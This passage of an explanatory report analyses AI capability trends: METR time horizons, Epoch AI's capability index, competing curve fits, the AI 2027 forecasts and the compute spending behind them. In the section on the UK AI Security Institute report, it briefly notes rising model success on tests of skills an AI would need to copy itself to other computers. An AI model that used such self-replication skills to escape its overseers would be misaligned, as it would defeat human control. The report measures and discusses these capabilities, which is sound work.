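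In its update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and the results were much weaker. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR thus reports both rapid progress on tasks that a program can check and direct evidence that this success doesn't carry over fully to research work. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

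### What all sides accept

METR and its critics disagree about how far the trend applies to real work and how long it will last. They have much less to dispute in these statements:

- On METR's software and research tasks, the best models' 50% horizon has grown from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026, and an exponential curve describes that growth well.
- The fitted doubling time is shorter for models released since 2023 than for the whole period since 2019.
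- A single model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more when the model is close to the limits of the suite.
- A 50% horizon of four hours doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every task shorter than that.
- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, in some cases by a factor of 40 or more.
- AI systems do better on self-contained tasks with automatic scoring than on messy work that people have to judge.

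## How benchmark scores become a trend line

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and most other benchmarks cover a much narrower range of difficulty. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long-term trend. A capability index covers a longer period by linking several benchmarks, but its growth rate depends on how researchers link them.

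### Why a single benchmark bends

Benchmark scores range from 0% to 100%, but the usable range is often narrower. Random guessing averages 25% on four-option questions, and faulty questions make a perfect score unattainable. Between these limits, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve.

Suppose that AI ability rises by exactly ten points a year on some underlying scale. A model needs an ability of 110 to score 50% on an easy test and 140 to score 50% on a hard one. With the formula in the next subsection and a slope of 0.2, the scores are:

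| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 110 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 120 | 88% | 2% |
| 3 | 130 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 140 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 150 | 99.97% | 88% |

Ability grew at the same pace throughout, but someone who followed only the easy test would conclude that progress nearly stopped after year 2. Someone who followed only the hard test would see almost no progress for two years and then an apparent breakthrough.

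Real scores follow a similar pattern. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a harder set of competition problems. The best-known models after it scored 7% on the competition problems in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 73% that December (o1) and 91% in August 2025 (GPT-5). Progress sped up in late 2024, but less than the raw scores suggest. Between June and December, scores on the competition problems rose nearly 30 times as fast as in the previous 15 months, while Epoch AI's capability index rose about six times as fast.

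### Joining benchmarks into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it better at separating models of similar capability, but it also saturates sooner.

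Researchers observe only the scores, so they have to estimate all three quantities together. Two models' scores on the same test indicate which model is more capable, and one model's scores on two tests indicate which test is harder. Chains of these comparisons can link an early model to a recent one even if they never took the same test. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, to find the values that best reproduced those scores. The current index uses a Bayesian version of the method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

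The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force the index to rise in a straight line. But the formula does define the unit so that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. At a slope of 0.2, ten points multiply the odds by 7.4. A different S-shaped curve could stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which might bend a straight trend.

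### Where the break falls

The index's rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 applies only to reasoning models. For non-reasoning models, Epoch AI reports 6 points a year. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to the scores of models that set a record for their type when they were released. The reasoning line covers 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line covers ten, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

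This analysis divides the trend by type of model. Earlier analyses looked for the date when the pace changed and found April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a pace of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after, using data going back to December 2021.

The 6-point rate depends heavily on GPT-4 because its score is about three points above the fitted line and comes eleven months before the next model in the series. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, far longer than any model since. A line through the other nine published scores rises by about 11 points a year.

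| Comparison | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, break in April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Earlier index analysis, break in April 2024 | About 8 points | About 15 points | 1.9 |
| Current analysis, split by type of model | 6 points | 14 points | 2.2 |
| Current analysis without GPT-4 | 11 points | 14 points | 1.3 |

Epoch AI includes GPT-4 because it considers it the first true frontier model in the dataset. Leaving it out also reduces the earlier period to a single year. But the comparison shows that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly during 2024. The data support the claim that progress has sped up since 2023 much better than the claim that reasoning models more than doubled its pace.

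Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of maths benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code but no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at around the same time, so timing alone cannot show which change mattered most.

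Automatic searches for a break in a trend can find one that isn't there. The Rosetta Stone researchers tested their search on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the search to flag possible changes for further study.

Epoch AI's data file separates the observed trend from its extension by labeling every date after 9 June 2026, when the last record-setting model came out, as beyond the fitted range. If the line continues, the best score will reach about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. That interval covers uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the line's slope will not change.

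### Which benchmarks enter, and with how much compute

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks the index now draws on. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, public leaderboards and model developers. A model needs at least four scores to be included. Epoch AI also corrects for guessing and known errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it found an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers, so it rescaled the scores to make the highest achievable one count as 100%.

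The choice of benchmarks matters because models have different strengths. Claude models tend to do better on programming tests than their overall score predicts and worse on tests with images, while Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Increasing the share of programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's position. Under the original method, even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

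Separate indices for maths and software engineering show how much a model's score depends on this selection. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show which field is advancing faster.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use to answer. Epoch AI takes each model's best result on each benchmark across all settings, including different levels of reasoning effort, so the index tracks the best that models can do regardless of how much compute they use. In an earlier version of the index, which scored the settings separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. At 14 points a year, that difference equals nearly four months of progress. Part of the growth since 2024 probably comes from using more compute on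 each answer.

Two analysts could test the same models on the same tasks and report very different growth rates if they set different token limits, even if each uses a single limit for every model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that success rates on its cybersecurity tasks rise by about the same amount each time the token limit doubles. Newer models also gain more from a high limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days under a lower limit.

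### What a point means

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A single value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others. Growth rates can also be meaningfully compared.

To make the scale easier to interpret, researchers convert it to time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year equals a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The two results are not fully independent, though, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 benchmarks.

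The conversion adds uncertainty to any projection. The Rosetta Stone paper extended its trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The researchers call this forecast naive because it leaves out the causes of the trend, such as growth in compute. They also found that the same method would have slightly underestimated progress if applied in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived.

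### A report that mainly describes results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, takes a more cautious approach. It summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems and tells readers that it "should not be read as a forecast". Most of its findings compare past results:

- On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025.
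- On cybersecurity tasks suited to a beginner in the profession, success rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025.
- On simplified tests of skills that an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025.

These statements would remain true if investment in AI stopped tomorrow. Many of the charts also show the best result so far as a stepped line, which has no slope for readers to extend.

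The summary is less careful when it states that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months". The figure describes the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, and the institute calls it an estimated upper bound on the doubling time. The present tense could lead readers to assume that the rate will continue. They have a reason to look ahead, since the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy and staying ahead of fast-changing risks as uses of the report.

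*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier estimated rate. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster rate did not depend on a single result. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

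By then the cybersecurity tests were close to saturation. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without a limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. With the limit, the results understate what the models can do.

### What an index can support about work outside tests

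An index is good evidence of which models perform better on tests and whether performance is improving faster than before. It can also predict scores on individual benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the Rosetta Stone method accounted for about 81% of the variation between models.

The trend in benchmark scores is much weaker evidence about jobs than about the tasks the benchmarks test. The acceleration since 2024 is clearest in maths and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, and progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

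Benchmarks based on paid work narrow the gap, and the index now includes several. Epoch AI reviewed these benchmarks in February 2026 and concluded that progress on them will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Employers also have to consider speed, price and how well a system fits with existing tools, none of which the index measures.

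Average scores can hide failures that matter to an employer. The Decoder reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of the tasks in the UK institute's study. An upgrade could hurt a company that relied on the model for one of those tasks, even though the overall score had risen. To turn a projected index score into a claim about jobs, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how much more paid work a model can do for each additional point.

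## Why one set of data supports several curves

Anyone who extends a trend past its last measurement has to choose a curve, and the measurements often don't show which one is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 statistical reanalysis of METR's time horizons, fitted four curves to the same test results, and all four matched the past about equally well. Three of them reach one distant milestone at dates up to two and a half years apart, and the fourth almost never reaches it.

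### Four curves through the same results

METR estimates a horizon for each AI model and then draws a trend through the horizons. The reanalysis does both steps at once. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and the reanalysis adds a random amount for each task because some are unusually hard or easy for their length. The random amount is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

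Each curve describes how ability rises with a model's release date:

- **Linear:** Ability rises by the same amount every year. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of task length, each equal step in ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. This is the familiar exponential trend, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months.
- **Quadratic:** Ability rises faster each year, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Growth of this kind is called superexponential.
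- **Power-law:** Ability rises with time raised to some power. This curve could bend either way, but the version that fits the data bends upwards.
- **Saturating:** Ability follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling.

The table gives the mean dates when each curve reaches two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters use the longer horizon, 125 years, as the point at which AI could take over all coding.

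| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

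The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the first milestone and 31 months apart for the second. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct. The reanalysis acknowledges that its intervals are also too narrow, because it treats the human task times as exact.

The main fit score is ELPD-LOO, short for "expected log predictive density, leave-one-out". To calculate it, analysts remove one result, fit the model to the rest, and record the probability that the model gives to the missing result. They repeat this for every result and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. Higher scores are better. The scores in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* differ by at most about six points. Over 1,000 results, six points would mean that the best curve gave the actual outcomes a probability only about 0.6% higher, on average, than the worst.

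A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. All four curves scored about 0.067.

Neither score is a strong test of a curve's shape. If one of GPT-5's results is missing, its results on other tasks still show how capable it is, whichever curve the analyst has chosen. A harder test would be to leave out all the newest models' results and predict them from those of older models.

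### Replies from METR

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis's author then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores moved to within about three points of each other. The author also argued that such old results are of doubtful value for forecasting.

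The longer record is hard to fit with any of the four smooth curves, because the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the trend. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, therefore tried a line with one bend, which fit best with the bend in early 2024. When Korenblit combined the bent and straight lines to get the best predictions, the bent line received 64% of the weight. Korenblit calls this a lean toward the bent line, since the two fit almost equally well.

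A bent line and a quadratic curve can describe the same past acceleration, but the bent line implies steady growth at the new rate, while the quadratic curve implies that growth will keep speeding up. The faster growth could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending and developers could no longer expand it so quickly.

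METR's November 2026 results show no such slowdown. At 4.3 months per doubling, the five-hour horizon of January 2026 would have grown to about 27 hours by late November, and the reported figure was about 40. Estimates of a single horizon are too uncertain for that gap to show whether the linear or the quadratic curve fits better.

METR's staff also disputed a claim about current capability. According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they described tasks of average difficulty for their length. A task picked at random may be unusually hard, and hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR's curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, so it already comes close to describing a random task. The reanalysis's author withdrew the statement that METR measured tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that METR's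 figure matched either definition of the horizon.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in estimated task times for real differences in difficulty. The linear curve reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a random task. This disagreement about measurement therefore matters about as much as the choice of curve.

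### How the scale affects the curve

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that recent progress was on the curve's nearly straight middle part. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. Overestimating GPT-2's horizon by a factor of 100 is an error of only about three minutes, while a 10% error on a five-hour horizon is half an hour. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would be much larger than the other, but in this fit it counts for little, so the newest models largely determine the S-curve.

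Later results contradict the paper's conclusion. The best horizon rose by roughly four hours in 2025, and straight-line growth would have added about the same in 2026. Instead, the best horizon had risen by about another 35 hours by November 2026.

*General capability and capabilities generally* raises the more basic objection that if a benchmark can rank models but not measure how far apart they are, a claim that capability is growing exponentially depends on the chosen scale.

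### Whether each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the curve's shape an adjustable setting in its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses METR's trend to predict when an "automated coder" will be able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much progress each doubling of the time horizon requires compared with the one before. Every doubling requires the same amount if the factor is 1, but at 0.9 each requires 10% less than the last, so the horizon grows superexponentially even if the underlying progress is steady. METR says in a note that changing this setting alone can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its true value.

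Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, reported a smaller effect. With his other settings unchanged, switching to an exponential trend delayed the projected arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought that date forward to 2030, so the starting growth rate mattered almost as much in his projection as the shape of the curve.

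The argument for a value below 1 is mainly conceptual. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that any AI is a finite system, whose horizon could keep rising from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 without ever becoming infinite.

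Even if the conceptual argument is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin. The four-curve reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the range the author had initially assumed for that date.

Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It avoids time horizons and directly estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It also rules out superexponential growth in capability. The date in the title is the model's median result.

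This model depends on other uncertain assumptions, especially how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more work each improvement lets AI take over. Kwa argues that researchers can estimate such quantities better by measuring how much AI speeds up real work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added this speed-up, along with revenue, to the evidence in its own model.

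### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The group's best-known work is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. One of the models behind it extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and to a superexponential one on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings on the second curve is:

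months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, take 29 months on this curve and 45 months on the exponential. On this curve, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

In a long critique of this model, a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, the curve would get there within 45 months. Yet the model fixed the reduction at 10%, with no range of uncertainty and little justification.

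The forecasters argued that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited the recent speed-up in METR's trend, but many other curves fit the speed-up equally well.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of these points but disagreed with titotal about method. Lifland agreed to drop an argument based on companies releasing their models sooner after training; titotal had shown that these earlier releases would make progress look faster than it was. An updated version of the model also gave the 10% an uncertainty range.

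The group's December 2025 model made much larger changes. With median settings, the old model had predicted a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model, which is also superexponential, predicted December 2031. The group attributes the five-year delay to these changes:

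- About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone. The old model had overlooked the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute used for experiments as a limit on progress.
- About one year came from updates to other settings, mostly those for the time horizon.

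The curve that titotal criticised made a difference of 20 months in the old model, while assumptions about research and its inputs account for about four of the five years. But by April 2026, according to *AI 2027 Tracker*, Kokotajlo had moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons. In November, the group's forecast for automated AI research was 2027.

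### How past projections turned out

Some earlier projections can now be compared with results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, made predictions for the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the group's own scenario.

| Projection | Projected | Measured | Likely source of the error |
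|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend: best 50% horizon in early 2026 | Under 3 hours | About 12 hours | Curve: growth rate too low |
| *AI 2027*: fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Curve: rise too steep |
| Survey: the same benchmark, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Curve: rise too steep |
| Survey: cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Assumption about developers, and no use of the trend |
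| Survey: using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Unclear |
| Survey: very hard maths (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | Accurate |
| Survey: machine-learning research (RE-Bench; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Accurate |
| Survey: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Outdated starting figure and growth rate too low |

The projection in the first row starts from the 50-minute horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Measurement error alone can't explain why the projection was too low, because even METR's lowest corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours and 20 minutes, is about twice as long. The rest of the gap comes from using the long-run growth rate.

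On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters expected scores to rise quickly towards a ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI considered whether faulty questions had held the scores down, but other analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. Epoch AI also couldn't rule out chance as the explanation. On Cybench, forecasters tended to call the test hard without extrapolating its trend, and many thought developers would avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities.

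The revenue forecast combined two errors of similar size. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the figure given, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth rate.

*AI 2027* also had a problem with its starting point. Progress fell well behind the scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, the group's estimate of the speed-up was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year, so most of the miss was a measurement error.

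The scenario's time-horizon prediction counts as a success or a failure depending on which version is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that fits the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

The group estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its quantitative predictions. That figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, which also includes qualitative predictions, rated 27 of 53 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Most of the rest were still emerging or too early to test.

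Wrong inputs can skew a model's forecast even when its structure stays the same. Tom Davidson's economic model of AI progress originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Nobody can check those dates yet, but the original inputs were too low.

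Forecasters can also go wrong when they apply a trend to a different kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes expecting AI time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. They turned out to be about 20 times as long. At METR's seven-month doubling time, that fivefold error equals about 16 months of progress, even if the forecaster's curve for METR's own tasks was exactly right.

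Accurate forecasts for the next year are weak evidence of who is right over the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant.

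## Assumptions about investment and revenue

Anyone who extrapolates from past AI progress assumes that its inputs will keep growing. The most expensive input is compute, and projecting that it will keep growing at its recent rate means assuming that someone will pay for the chips. Whoever pays will want to earn the money back.

### What growth in compute costs

The compute that companies buy in a year equals the dollars they spend multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. The same relationship holds for growth factors:

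growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Recent figures fit this identity well. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets, mainly chips and data centres, was growing about 70% a year. On its November dashboard, Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.53, close to the measured 2.5-fold growth in newly sold compute.

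The identity is true by definition, but capex only approximates spending on chips because it also includes buildings and power equipment. If companies spent a growing share on buildings, capex growth would overstate the growth in compute. Price-performance is also less steady than an annual rate suggests, since it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, uses a long-run average improvement of 30% a year. At that rate, 70% more spending buys only 2.2 times as much compute.

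The identity also shows how much spending a projection requires. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. For the whole industry's compute to grow that fast, spending would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 every year (4 ÷ 1.49). The table starts from an assumed $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027 and keeps price-performance growing by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Annual growth in spending | Annual growth in compute bought | Spending in 2030 | Compute bought in 2030, relative to 2027 |
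|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5× | $1 trillion | 3× |
| 30% | 1.9× | $2.2 trillion | 7× |
| 70% | 2.5× | $4.9 trillion | 16× |
| 168% (2.7-fold) | 4× | $19 trillion | 64× |

Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output, so $19 trillion would be somewhat less than 19% of it. If price-performance grew only 30% a year, fourfold growth would cost $29 trillion in 2030.

### A growing share of the world's chips

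OpenAI was able to grow fourfold while the cloud companies' spending grew only 70% a year because it started with a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and less than that a year earlier. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as recommending posts on social media and running smaller developers' models.

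A developer with fast-growing revenue can outbid other users for compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without increasing the world's total supply.

This source of growth has a limit. In Epoch AI's scenario, where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year against threefold for the world, their share follows a simple formula:

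share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share is 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. During the sixth year, the share given by the formula passes 100%, which is impossible.

The timing depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, which is closer to the rate for 2026, the two companies reach an 80% share after a little over three years, in early 2029. Starting from a share of 15% instead of 20% delays this by only about eight months.

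Once the two companies use most of the world's compute, the whole industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold a year to keep up fourfold growth, as in the last row of the table. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It therefore expects that within a few years the leading developers will dominate the industry, their compute will grow more slowly, or both.

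Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly at that point, and the identity shows why. If spending stayed at its 2027 level, purchases from 2028 to 2030 would still add about seven times as much compute as those of 2027, because chips keep improving. Ignoring retired chips, if the 2027 purchases made up 60% of the stock at the end of that year, as 2.5-fold annual growth implies, the stock would be about five times as large three years later, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

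Such a slowdown would still affect capability. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon's growth rate changes in proportion to compute's growth rate, so a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.7-fold would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 18 months.

### Whether revenue can keep up with spending

*AI in 2030* bases its case for continued investment on revenue. At the time of the report, the largest AI developers earned billions of dollars a year, and their revenue was growing two- to threefold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The report estimates that the computing clusters used to train the largest models would by then cost about $200 billion. Developers could invest in stages, with growing sales as evidence that each further stage was worthwhile.

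The report adds the condition that AI must be able to speed up a meaningful fraction of the work people can do remotely. If capabilities stalled, investors might see little return from large training runs, and companies might focus on selling existing models more cheaply. Epoch AI considered the trend secure until about 2028 because companies had already planned the next generation of clusters.

One of the report's comparisons is already out of date. The report calculated that Nvidia's annual revenue would have to reach about $200 billion to match what investors were then paying for its shares. Nvidia took in $212 billion in just the six months to October 2026.

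The argument makes it plausible that a developer earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year could pay for a $200 billion cluster. It does not show that the industry as a whole could spend $19 trillion a year, because the cost of the leading clusters had been rising only 1.9-fold a year, well short of 2.7-fold.

What the industry can afford depends on how quickly revenue grows. If companies spend a constant share of their revenue on compute, spending grows at the same rate as revenue:

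| Annual growth in revenue | Affordable growth in compute bought |
|---|---|
| 1.7× | 2.5× |
| 2× | 3× |
| 2.7× | 4× |
| 3× | 4.5× |

In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman said that AI companies would find it very hard to keep tripling their revenue but could plausibly double it every year until 2030. Doubling would support threefold annual growth in compute. To sustain fourfold annual growth, companies would have to raise the share of revenue they spend, to 2.4 times its starting level after three years. Investors may accept that for a while if they expect large profits later, so revenue does not strictly limit spending in any single year.

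### Lead times

Even investors who expect AI to pay off may want to see results before they commit more money. Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that this caution would slow the growth of compute. Scaling a thousandfold at once would cost at least a thousand times as much, and the loss would be enormous if the returns fell short. Investors are therefore more likely to fund expansion in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each.

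Each step also takes longer than the one before. Edelman and Ho call the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model its lead time, and they estimate how it rises with the size of the investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
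| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, they conclude that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. In their extrapolation, longer lead times push that date back to about 2035. An extra year for each tenfold increase would alone add less than two years, but they have the delays accumulate as the scale increases.

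Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect could be half as large. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it secures funding. Better evidence about the economic value of new models could also let investors commit before a model is on sale. The argument applies most directly to a developer's total compute, since the developer could keep enlarging its biggest training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

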